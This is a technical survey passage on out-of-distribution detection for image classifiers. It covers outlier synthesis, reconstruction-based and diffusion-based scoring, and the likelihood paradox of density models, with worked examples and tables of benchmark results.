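To cover the whole edge, Vernekar and colleagues first learn the class surfaces with a conditional variational autoencoder, then place outliers around them. The encoder h maps an image to a narrow Gaussian distribution over codes, and the decoder g turns a code back into an image. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping these distributions close to one standard Gaussian, so that neighbouring codes decode to similar images. Both networks receive the class label, which gives each class its own surface. A code has 8 numbers for MNIST and 10 for Fashion-MNIST.

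The first kind of outlier, type I, lies off the surface. For a training image x with mean code z = h(x), the method computes the decoder's Jacobian

$$J(x)=\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\bigg|_{z=h(x)}$$

For MNIST this is a table of 784 rows and 8 columns, and each column records how every pixel changes when one of the code's numbers changes slightly. The columns therefore span the tangent directions. The normal directions are the vectors v for which Jᵀv = 0, and there are 784 − 8 = 776 independent ones. The method picks a random unit vector v among their combinations and sets

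$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta v$$

where β, here the length of the push, is a random number between 0.1 and 1.0.

Type II outliers lie on the surface but at the edge of the region that the class fills. The method fits a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to the codes of each class, and finds the radius r of the ellipsoid

$$(z-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)=r^2$$

that contains 95% of them. It then picks random points on the ellipsoid and decodes them into images. These outliers are not very extreme. If the codes follow an eight-dimensional Gaussian exactly, half of them lie within a radius of 2.7, and the 95% ellipsoid has a radius of 3.9. By construction, one training image in twenty is further out than the outliers.

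Finally, an ordinary classifier learns the real classes plus one extra class that contains both types of outlier. The probability it assigns to that class is usually the detector's score.

### A push along the normal of a curve

Suppose images had only two pixels and the data lay on the curve y = x². At the point (1, 1) the curve has slope 2, so the unit tangent is (1, 2)/√5 and the unit normal is (−2, 1)/√5. Moving 0.5 along the normal gives a new point at about (0.55, 1.22). The curve's height at that x-value is about 0.31, so the new point is well off the curve and is a valid outlier.

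A push of length t leads to (1 − 2t/√5, 1 + t/√5). With s = t/√5, this point lies on the curve when

$$1+s=(1-2s)^2$$

which gives s = 0 or s = 1.25. The second solution is a push of about 2.8, which lands at (−1.5, 2.25), back on the curve. If the data cover that part of the curve, the classifier will learn to reject a point that looks just like a training example. Trouble starts even before that. Beyond a push of 1.12, the new point is closer to the left arm of the curve than to the point it started from.

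A push shorter than the surface's reach cannot produce a familiar image, because the starting point remains the nearest point on the surface. The reach of this curve is 0.5. Vernekar and colleagues chose their range of pushes without estimating the reach of their surfaces.

The example exaggerates the danger that a normal line will meet the surface again, because in a plane there is only one normal line at each point and the curve bends across it. In 784 dimensions, a line in a random normal direction will almost never meet an eight-dimensional surface again. Curvature is a greater concern when the method computes the Jacobian. The method finds the tangent directions at the decoded image, which may be some distance from the original, and on a sharply curved surface the tangents at those two points can differ considerably.

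### Results on digits and clothing

The table gives the FPR95 in per cent. The Mahalanobis detector is the best-known feature-cluster method.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Generated outliers | Confident classifier | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 1.6 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 94.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 4.1 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 2.4 |
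| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten letters | 6.4 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 10.1 |
| Digits 0–4 | Handwritten letters | 3.7 | 22.1 | 26.4 | 12.9 |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 23.0 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 50.0 |
| Five Fashion-MNIST classes | The other five | 19.7 | 55.8 | 29.2 | 75.8 |

These were strong results for 2019. The extra class hardly affected accuracy, which fell from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST. Vernekar and colleagues gave their method some advantage by choosing its settings partly by performance on one OOD set per experiment (the letters, for Fashion-MNIST) and by reporting the better of two possible scores. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector had a larger advantage because their settings were tuned separately for each OOD set.

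The method did worst on the held-out digits. Even an ordinary classifier with no outlier training did better there, with an FPR95 of 18.2% using its highest class probability as the score. MC-dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, reached 15.7%.

Held-out digits are hard to detect because neither type of outlier resembles them. A random push normal to the manifold adds faint specks, mostly in the background, which never look like an unseen digit such as a 7. A type II outlier from the class of 1s is only an unusual 1. An unseen digit differs from the familiar ones in a few particular directions that together form a clean pen stroke, and a random combination of 776 directions will almost never produce that stroke.

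Letters consist of pen strokes too, yet the classifier trained on digits 0–4 accepted only 3.7% of them, possibly because they come from EMNIST, a separate collection whose images were prepared slightly differently. A classifier trained to notice faint changes in the background could detect such differences regardless of shape. Digits 5–9 were prepared in the same way as digits 0–4, so only their shape could distinguish them. If this explanation is right, the 1.6% in the first row is weak evidence of how well the method recognises new shapes.

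All these experiments used grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and Vernekar and colleagues left colour photographs to later work. They noted that covering all 776 normal directions around every image would take a great many outliers, but a few were enough to get these results. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels could have around 150,000 normal directions.

### Where each step can fail

The type I step assumes that the code has as many numbers as the surface has dimensions. If the code is too short, some of the directions treated as normal are really tangent. Stanczuk and colleagues estimated that MNIST has 152 dimensions, and if that is right, 144 of the 776 supposedly normal directions are tangent. This does limited damage because a random push has on average only 19% of its squared length in those 144 directions and still leads mostly away from the surface. Guth and colleagues found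 that almost every direction is tangent for a densely textured photograph, so the same push there would produce another ordinary photograph. If the code is too long, the method treats some normal directions as tangent and never places type I outliers along them.

The same arithmetic suggests that the Jacobian may contribute little. A random direction in 784 dimensions has only about 1% of its squared length along eight given tangents, so adding plain noise to the training images would produce nearly the same type I outliers. A second classifier trained on outliers made this way would be a useful control.

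The step also assumes that familiar images are closer to the surface than the outliers are. A push between 0.1 and 1.0, spread over 784 pixels, changes a typical pixel by only one to nine brightness steps out of 255. Sensor noise of 1% of the brightness range moves a photograph about 0.28 from the surface, which is farther than a fifth of the type I outliers are. MNIST images avoid this problem because their backgrounds are perfectly black, but camera photographs would not.

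Generating type II outliers requires the codes of each class to form a single cluster. Suppose that 90% of 7s are plain and 10% have a crossbar, and that the codes are single numbers, clustered tightly around 0 for the plain 7s and around 6 for the crossed ones. The mean is 0.6. To include 95% of the codes, the "ellipsoid" must include half of the crossed 7s, so one edge is at about 6, and half the outliers are ordinary crossed 7s. The gap between the two clusters contains no outliers. Training the autoencoder draws the clusters together, which reduces the problem, but the decoder must then produce images that are half one kind of 7 and half the other.

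The method also places each class's outliers without checking where the other classes are, so it needs gaps between them. If some 4s shade into 9s, an outlier from the edge of the 4s may be a normal 9. How badly this confuses the classifier depends on how common such outliers are. At an image where real images have density p and outliers have density q, the ideal classifier gives the outlier class the probability

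$$\frac{wq}{wq+p}$$

where w is the weight of outliers in the loss. Vernekar and colleagues used w = 0.1. Where real images and outliers are equally common, the outlier class therefore gets a probability of only 9%, and it reaches 50% only where outliers are ten times as common. A low weight protects familiar images, but it also makes the detector slower to reject unfamiliar ones that resemble them.

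The last step relies on the classifier learning to recognise the edge of the data, but it may instead learn an easier difference between real and artificial images. Every type II outlier has passed through the decoder, and variational autoencoders tend to produce slightly blurred images, so the classifier could learn to reject blur. Adding decoded images from well inside the ellipsoid to the training set, with their correct class labels, would prevent this.

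### Outliers in feature space

Most later methods place the outliers in a classifier's feature space, which has far fewer dimensions. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, short for virtual outlier synthesis, fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with one covariance shared by all classes. They draw random vectors from each Gaussian and keep only the least likely as outliers. In training, they use the energy

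$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k}e^{f_k(x)}$$

where f_k is the classifier's score for class k. The energy is low when at least one class has a high score, and a small additional network learns to tell real features from outliers by their energy. VOS needs no surface in pixel space. In place of the multi-class hypothesis, it assumes that each class forms one Gaussian cluster in feature space.

Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detectors, networks that find and label the objects in a photograph. With PASCAL VOC as the familiar data and objects from MS-COCO as the unfamiliar data, VOS had an FPR95 of 47.5%, compared with 60.9% for GAN outliers and 56.9% for the energy score without outliers.

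Most later methods try to avoid using the Gaussian. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), or NPOS, makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It picks the training features furthest from their neighbours, adds random noise to them, and keeps the results furthest from all the training features. *OVOR* (2024) points out that some of these outliers can still lie among the training samples. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a sampling method that travels long distances through feature space, which makes the outliers more varied.

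The method closest to the type I step is Karzanov and Detyniecki's (2026) *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS). For each class, they find the directions that account for about 90% of the variance in the features and treat the rest as leading off the manifold. They start at the class mean μ and move along one of these low-variance directions v to the point μ + αv. To set α, they measure how unusual some held-out familiar images are and choose a distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles. This is more careful than using a fixed range of pushes because the distance adapts to the spread of familiar images.

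Real unfamiliar images, however, do not seem to lie mainly in those low-variance directions. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) compared the features of familiar and near-OOD images in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The near-OOD features had about 95% of their length within the subspace that the training features occupy. Their average distance from the subspace was 1.24, compared with 0.96 for familiar images, so they were only slightly further away. An outlier that differs from the class mean only in low-variance directions therefore seems quite unlike a real unfamiliar image.

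Abrahao also reran VOS and NPOS on OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the highest class probability as the score, the AUROC on near-OOD images was 87.6% for both methods and 88.0% for a plain classifier. With the energy score, NPOS gained less than a point and VOS almost nothing. Training on real images from outside the familiar classes raised the AUROC to 94.9%. The real outliers most similar to a familiar class were the most useful. The 13,035 most similar gave the same benefit as all 29,850, although Abrahao notes that the groups differed in size, so similarity may not be the only reason.

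Real outliers can resemble the test images too closely. Abrahao found that this resemblance had inflated the average AUROC by about 11 points when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data. Abrahao's method, which generates outliers by shuffling features between images, reached 92.3% on CIFAR-10 with the energy score but did slightly worse than a plain classifier on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

### Outliers from diffusion models

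Diffusion models have made it practical again to generate outliers as full-size images. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) introduced Dream-OOD, which trains an image encoder so that its features match the embeddings Stable Diffusion uses for class names. Stable Diffusion can then generate an image from any feature vector, and Dream-OOD gives it vectors from the low-density parts of each class. Its 2024 successor, NCIS, replaces the simple perturbation of these vectors with a learned non-linear one.

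*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for outliers on the boundaries between classes. It changes each training feature in small steps, always in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It then takes the features that needed the fewest steps, pushes them slightly past the boundary, and uses the diffusion model to turn the results into images. The method relies heavily on the multi-class hypothesis, because the images show something between two classes only if there is a gap between them. If the classes touch, a feature that has crossed the boundary is a normal member of the other class.

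*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steers the diffusion model while it removes noise. At each step, the method nudges the image toward higher energy or toward features far from those of the training images. It combines weak and strong nudges because outliers too close to the data are indistinguishable from it, and those too far away are too easy to separate.

The table's CIFAR-100 figures come from Liao and colleagues, its ImageNet-100 figures from Gao and colleagues, and its near-OOD averages, over four data sets, from Karzanov and Detyniecki. ImageNet-100 is a selection of 100 ImageNet classes.

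| Source of outliers | CIFAR-100, FPR95 (lower is better) | ImageNet-100, FPR95 (lower is better) | Near-OOD, AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 80.2 | 48.7 | 84.6 |
| GAN | 87.4 | 85.4 | |
| VOS | 74.0 | 49.0 | 86.2 |
| NPOS | 46.7 | 44.0 | |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3 | 38.8 | 85.8 |
| NCIS | | 33.9 | 92.0 |
| BOOD | 10.7 | 35.4 | |
| GOOD | | 17.7 | |
| GCOS | | | 93.5 |

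GOOD's 17.7% is only partly due to its outliers. With the ordinary energy score, its FPR95 is 30.8%, the best in the column but only about three points ahead of NCIS. The rest of the improvement comes from a combined score whose weights depend on how the whole set of test images differs from the familiar ones. A system that must score each image as it arrives can't compute this combined score. Gao and colleagues also report an FPR95 of 19.5% on CIFAR-100, but this isn't comparable with BOOD's figure because their classifier already had 48.3% without outliers, compared with 80.2% in Liao and colleagues' experiments.

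The first two columns mostly test far-OOD images, such as textures, landscapes and house numbers. Results on near-OOD images are less consistent. On dog breeds absent from training, Dream-OOD had an AUROC of 79.0%, lower than the 88.4% of a classifier trained without outliers, while VOS, NCIS and GCOS all exceeded 99%. On defective versions of familiar industrial products, VOS lowered the AUROC from 94.9% to 80.4%, and GCOS raised it only to 95.6%. The test sets for these methods may also be small. For the classifier without outliers and the four methods that train on them, the FPR95 figures are all multiples of 5% for the dogs and of 1/65 for the products, which suggests test sets of about 20 and 65 images. The figures for the other detectors in the same comparison do not fit this pattern.

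On retinal scans, even GCOS, the best of these methods, had an FPR95 of 73%. The familiar classes are five stages of diabetic eye disease, and the unfamiliar scans show other eye diseases. The five stages divide a continuum, so there is little reason to expect gaps between them.

More realistic outliers are also more likely to contain something familiar. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), a generator painted unfamiliar objects into pictures of streets. It also altered familiar objects, which stayed in the outlier class until the researchers corrected the annotations. A quarter of the outliers was enough for most of the improvement, so a designer can discard any generated picture that might show a familiar object.

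## Scoring an image by its distance from a learned manifold

A detector can also measure how far each incoming image lies from the manifold, with no need for artificial outliers or class labels. The designer trains a map R that takes any input to a nearby point on the manifold of the training images. The score is the size of the correction:

$$s(x)=\lVert x-R(x)\rVert$$

An image that is already on the manifold should come back unchanged and score zero.

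### A plane in three dimensions

The simplest manifold is a flat subspace. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the one that best fits the training data, and R then maps each input to the nearest point on it.

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightnesses a, b and c. In the training images, a and b lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and c is their average, apart from slight noise. These images lie near the plane a + b − 2c = 0, so the score is

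$$s=\frac{|a+b-2c|}{\sqrt 6}$$

A familiar image such as (0.50, 0.60, 0.56) scores 0.008. The image (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) scores 0.33 because its third pixel is far too bright. The image (0, 1, 0.5) scores exactly zero because the score only measures distance from the surface, and this image lies on it. But it is outside the support, since its first two pixels have values that never occur in training. It is 0.57 away from the nearest familiar image, further than the image that scored 0.33 is.

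For the score to work, new images from the training distribution must lie close to the learned surface, and OOD images must lie far from it. The manifold hypothesis supports only the first condition, and only if the learned surface matches the real one. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) assume both conditions in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*. They use a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns images into Gaussian codes and reconstructs them exactly except for rounding errors. They argue that the network amplifies these errors just off the manifold, where the density changes abruptly. However, the inequality behind this argument gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not show that the error will be large. With an added penalty for unusual codes, the method averaged over 95% AUROC on ImageNet.

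### Autoencoders

An autoencoder replaces the plane with a curved surface, and its reconstruction error is the score. The problem of the point (0, 1, 0.5) remains, because the decoder accepts any code, including codes that no familiar image produces. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct points that are far from all training data, and warns that an attacker could exploit this.

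One remedy is to check the code as well. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) added the distance between an image's code and the average training code, scaled by the spread of the codes. This would catch (0, 1, 0.5), which is five times as far from the centre of the plane as any familiar image in the same direction. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) instead compresses the code space as much as possible, so that familiar codes fill it and leave little room for unfamiliar ones.

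Neither remedy helps if an unfamiliar image has both an ordinary code and a low reconstruction error.

### Projection onto a GAN's outputs

The images that a GAN's generator G can produce also form a surface. To project an image x onto it, one searches for the input vector z that minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖. AnoGAN, an early detector of this kind, was designed to find signs of disease in medical scans.

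Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, tested whether the manifold of images a good GAN can generate passes through real images. One of the GANs they tested, StyleGAN-XL, has an FID of 1.88 on CIFAR-10, so its images are statistically very close to real ones. For each image they tested, they started from the closest of about 500 generated images, adjusted its latent vector z for 500 to 750 steps, and repeated the search about four times. The search recovered generated images almost exactly, but the error on training images was about ten times larger. For a photograph of a bird, the closest match was a realistic picture of a different bird.

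So the first condition failed even for the GAN's training images. The search may have missed some better matches, since a search that works on generated images may not work on real ones. But a generator can have a low FID without coming close to any particular photograph, so the result is less surprising than it looks.

The second condition also failed. A GAN trained only on blue herons reconstructed many sports cars about as accurately as herons, because it kept the background and removed the car. It reconstructed plain-colour images, and some house numbers from SVHN, more accurately than herons. When these two kinds of image were the outliers, most of the GANs did worse than chance. A much simpler detector, which scores an image by its distance from the nearest training image, always beat chance when it used a perceptual distance called LPIPS. LPIPS compares two images by their features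 in a network trained to recognise objects, rather than pixel by pixel.

### Corrupting and restoring an image

Diffusion models offer another way to build R. The detector damages the image, and a diffusion model trained on familiar images repairs it. If the image was familiar, the repair should resemble the original. If not, the model should pull it towards the familiar images, so the repair differs greatly from the original.

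Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, add noise to the image at 100 levels, restore each noisy version, and measure each restored image's distance from the original by both squared pixel error and LPIPS. They standardise the 200 distances using held-out familiar images, then average them. The noise limits how much information reaches the model, as a short code does in an autoencoder, but the designer can change the amount of noise after training.

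Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, cover half of the image with an 8 by 8 checkerboard and let the model fill in the hidden squares. They repeat this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and use the median LPIPS distance as the score.

The table gives AUROC in per cent from Graham and colleagues' experiments. Each column names the familiar images first.

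| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | CelebA, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, pixel error | 3.2 | 75.3 | 42.1 | 2.7 | 99.4 |
| Autoencoder, pixel error and code distance | 4.5 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 9.6 | 99.3 |
| Diffusion, one noise level, pixel error | 37.8 | 60.2 | 80.2 | 67.3 | 90.4 |
| Diffusion, 100 levels, pixel error | 40.2 | 70.3 | 86.3 | 77.5 | 97.3 |
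| Diffusion, 100 levels, LPIPS | 98.5 | 50.5 | 98.3 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Diffusion, 100 levels, both distances | 97.9 | 68.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.0 |

The autoencoder separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN very well but ranked them in the wrong order, giving an AUROC of 3.2%. Reversing the score would raise this to 96.8% but lower the AUROC on CelebA from 75.3% to 24.7%, and a designer does not know in advance which kind of image the detector will receive.

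Graham and colleagues emphasise the range of noise levels, but for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, going from one level to 100 gained less than three points, whereas switching from pixel error to LPIPS gained 58. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap on this pair, with 15.5% for pixel error and 99.2% for LPIPS. Much of the improvement therefore comes from a network already trained on labelled photographs, so it is weak evidence that distance from a manifold in pixel space separates the two data sets. LPIPS is not always better, and it performed at chance when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and faces were the unfamiliar data.

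### Why unfamiliar images come back intact

To reconstruct photographs, a network has to represent edges, smooth areas and textures, which also make up unfamiliar objects. A house number is mostly smooth areas with a few edges, so a model that can rebuild a detailed photograph can easily rebuild a house number. A model trained on house numbers can't rebuild a detailed photograph as easily, which is why the autoencoder reached 99.4% with SVHN as the familiar data. Graham and colleagues also found that autoencoders did better across their data sets when the familiar images had simpler textures than the unfamiliar ones.

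Upside-down photographs test this explanation well because they contain the same edges and textures in the wrong arrangement. When Graham and colleagues used upside-down CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar data, the autoencoder's AUROC was 50.1% and their full diffusion method's was only 63.2%.

A longer code makes the problem worse. In PCA, the squared error is the squared length of the image along the discarded directions, so each added component lowers the error or leaves it unchanged for every image, familiar or not. The error is zero for every image when there are as many components as pixels.

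Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, worked out when the ranking reverses in a diffusion model. Let p be the distribution of familiar images and q that of the OOD images. At a given noise level, let D_p and D_q be the denoisers with the lowest possible mean squared error on each. If y is the noisy version of x, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\lVert x-D_p(y)\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}_p\lVert x-D_p(y)\rVert^2=B+\mathbb{E}_q\lVert D_p(y)-D_q(y)\rVert^2$$

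$$B=\mathbb{E}_q\lVert x-D_q(y)\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}_p\lVert x-D_p(y)\rVert^2$$

The left side of the first equation is the model's error on OOD images minus its error on familiar ones. The last term is the extra error from having learned the wrong distribution, and it is never negative. B compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. If the OOD images are easy enough to denoise, B is negative enough to outweigh the last term, and the model's error is lower on OOD images than on familiar ones.

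Dividing B by the noise variance gives the difference between the two kinds of image in average effective dimension, the quantity that Guth and colleagues measured. Suppose the familiar photographs have an average effective dimension of 1,000, the house numbers have 300, and the noise variance is 0.001. Then B is −0.7. If having learned the wrong distribution adds 0.3 to the model's error on the house numbers, its error is 0.6 on them and 1.0 on the photographs. In Javid and colleagues' measurements, with SVHN as the OOD data and CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, this added error offset only 18% to 51% of the deficit.

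Even if the manifold hypothesis holds for both familiar and unfamiliar images, the detector can fail because the unfamiliar images lie on a simpler manifold.

### OOD images between two classes

The ranking can also reverse when the OOD images are no simpler than the familiar ones. Javid and colleagues analyse a case where the familiar images lie on two parallel sheets, like two classes with a gap between them, and the OOD images lie halfway between the sheets.

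Let the sheets be 2 apart. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the ideal denoiser can usually identify which sheet an image came from. Its mean squared error in the direction between the sheets is about 0.07 for familiar images and 0.64 for OOD images. With a standard deviation of 2, it can't identify the sheet, so it averages the two possibilities and returns a point near the middle. The error is then about 0.80 for familiar images and 0.17 for OOD images. Drawing a random restoration, which lies on one sheet or the other, still gives familiar images the larger error. The OOD error becomes 1.0, but the familiar error rises to about 1.6 because the restoration often lands on the wrong sheet.

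The noise must therefore be weak compared with the gap between classes, and designers rarely know how wide that gap is.

### Adding a second signal

A noisy image could have come from many different clean images, and the spread of those possibilities contains information that the reconstruction error loses. In the two-sheet example, the spread is greatest halfway between the sheets, exactly where the OOD images are. With noise of variance σ² added to the image, the covariance of the possible clean images is

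$$\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid y)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial D_p(y)}{\partial y}$$

so one can estimate it by changing the noisy image slightly and seeing how much the denoised image changes. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the largest few eigenvalues of this covariance as the score. These measure the spread in the directions where it is greatest.

Shoushtari and colleagues report an average AUROC of 86.9% over 12 pairings of CelebA, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They chose the noise levels and the averaging method using a validation set. In a separate comparison that used the same settings for every pair, the average was 83.4%, against 65.2% for plain squared error. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CelebA as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 70.0% in the main results but 44.8% with the shared settings.

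Their proof also doesn't support their claim that a model's denoising error must be larger on average for OOD images than for familiar ones. It compares two denoisers on the same images, whereas a detector uses one denoiser on two kinds of image. The later decomposition by Javid and colleagues, including Shoushtari, shows that the claim can be false.

DUO combines reconstruction error with a similar measure of sensitivity, taken inside the network instead of at its output. It shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, records how an intermediate layer responds, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses. Javid and colleagues choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies of them. They also use only familiar images to set the weight of each signal.

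The table gives AUROC percentages from Javid and colleagues' comparison, with the familiar images named first. The last column gives the time per image on one graphics processor.

| Method | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CelebA | Average of 12 pairs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and restore (Graham and colleagues) | 61.8 | 94.4 | 87.0 | 49.6 | 81.7 | 3.62 |
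| Cover and fill in (Liu and colleagues) | 60.1 | 82.1 | 74.8 | 59.5 | 77.1 | 190.85 |
| EigenScore | 88.0 | 81.0 | 66.1 | 42.7 | 83.8 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 87.6 | 98.6 | 83.9 | 54.4 | 89.7 | 0.28 |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is the most useful, since the two data sets have similar textures and the restoration methods barely beat chance. Results depend heavily on the setup. Liu and colleagues reported 99.2% for their method on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but it gets 82.1% here. DUO is still close to chance when CIFAR-100 is the familiar data and the unfamiliar images are faces. It averages 99.9% when the familiar data are large face photographs and the unfamiliar data are animal faces or microscope images.

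Other methods do not use reconstruction. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, add noise to a medical image in five steps and record the model's noise estimates and how they change from step to step. They flag images whose values are unusually high or low compared with those of familiar images, so an easy image does not automatically pass. The average AUROC over six medical data sets was 83.3% for classes held out of the familiar data set and 93.7% for other data sets. A reconstruction-based diffusion model averaged 75.8% and 77.4%.

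It is less clear what this score measures. On held-out types of blood cell, a model trained on tissue slides reached 89.6%, slightly more than the 88.6% reached by a model trained on the familiar blood cells. Distance from the manifold of familiar images can't explain the first model's result, because it was not trained on any of those images.

### Settings and signs of failure

To score an image by reconstruction, a designer has to choose a distance measure and either a code length or a noise level. Each choice can go wrong in two ways.

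| Setting | Mistake | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Code length | Too short | Held-out familiar images lose visible detail, and the most detailed ones get the highest scores |
| Code length | Too long | Plain-colour or upside-down images come back as accurately as familiar ones |
| Noise level or mask size | Too small | Every image comes back almost unchanged |
| Noise level or mask size | Too large | Repeated restorations of one familiar image show different things |
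| Distance measure | Pixel error | Scores rise with the amount of texture, and blank images score lowest |
| Distance measure | LPIPS | Visibly wrong restorations get low scores |

Estimates of intrinsic dimension differ too widely to determine the code length, and no single length works in every case. Graham and colleagues varied the size of an autoencoder that rebuilds images from a memory of stored patterns. With four layers and a memory of 2,000, its AUROC rose from 56.9% to 91.5% for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST but fell from 98.6% to 89.3% for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

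The useful range of noise is easier to find by inspection. Graham and colleagues' model of house numbers has 1,000 noise levels. Its restorations of familiar images still resembled the originals up to level 500 or 600, while those of unfamiliar images began to differ after level 100. Above about level 700, the model produced essentially new images. Masks have a similar limit. With MNIST as the familiar data and Japanese characters as the unfamiliar data, Liu and colleagues' method reached 98.4% with a checkerboard mask but 47.9% with a single square over the middle quarter of the image, because too little of the digit remained to restore it.

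Pixel error and LPIPS fail on different images, so using both is safer than choosing one. A designer can check for the texture problem without OOD images by comparing the scores of held-out familiar images with their file sizes after lossless compression. If the scores rise closely with file size, the detector is mostly measuring detail and will probably accept any unfamiliar image that is plainer than the training data.

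## Scoring an image by its probability density

A density detector fits a probability model to the training images and rejects any image whose density under the model is below a threshold. Bishop proposed this in 1994, arguing that a classifier's answers deserve little trust where training images are rare. Because a density must integrate to one, raising it on the training images lowers it elsewhere, presumably on unfamiliar images.

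There is also a formal argument for scoring by density. If p is the distribution of familiar images and q that of OOD images, the best possible test compares p(x) with q(x). *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that thresholding the density is optimal when q is uniform. But images drawn uniformly look like static, which OOD detectors rarely need to identify.

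### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on Glow, a normalizing flow, which gives an exact density for each image x from its Gaussian code z:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log density of the code, and the second measures how much the map stretches the space around x. The table gives the average result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by D. A lower number means a higher density.

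| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images, under a model trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.464 | 2.389 | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was meant to recognise. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, which over an image's 3,072 dimensions is a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁴ in density.

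PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder ranked the same data sets in the same wrong order. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the result, and the gap in density was present throughout training. The effect runs in only one direction, since Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10. Although Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher density to SVHN, it never generates images that look like house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all under this model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

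*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an analysis by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, who explain the paradox through entropy. The average negative log density of OOD images is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$$

The entropy H(q) is the lowest average that any model could reach on those images, and the second term is the penalty for using a model of the wrong data. The last column of the table gives a rough value for H(q). With that value, the penalty for house numbers is about 0.33 bits per dimension, but their entropy is about 1.41 bits per dimension lower than that of the photographs, so the penalty offsets less than a quarter of that difference in entropy. Javid and colleagues' decomposition of denoising error has the same form.

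Over a whole image, 0.33 bits per dimension still adds up to about 1,000 bits of evidence that a house number is not a CIFAR-10 photograph. But a detector can use that evidence only if it has a second model to compare with the first.

### High density with almost no probability

Thin surfaces can explain how a model gives images a high density and never generates them. Take a flat Gaussian piece with a standard deviation of 1 along d directions and 0.01 across the other D − d. If it holds a share w of the total probability, the log density at its centre is

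$$\log w-\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi+(D-d)\log 100$$

Each thin direction multiplies the density by 100. A piece with d = 10 has ten more thin directions than a piece with d = 20, so its density is 10²⁰ times as high, a difference of 46 nats in log-density. If the thinner piece holds only 1% as much probability as the other, its density is still 10¹⁸ times as high, a difference of 41 nats. The densities are equal only if the thinner piece holds 10²⁰ times less probability, in which case samples would almost never come from it.

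The same differences that hold at the centres also hold on average for random samples. Suppose D = 784, familiar images come from the 20-dimensional piece, and the model places 1% as much probability on a distant 10-dimensional piece where the OOD images lie. A density detector would then have an AUROC of about 7%.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives this explanation for real image models. The volume a model assigns around an image grows with the local dimension, so images of lower dimension than the training data can have high density but negligible probability. The pattern is one-way because high density over the larger volume around a higher-dimensional image would mean high probability, and the model would generate such images.

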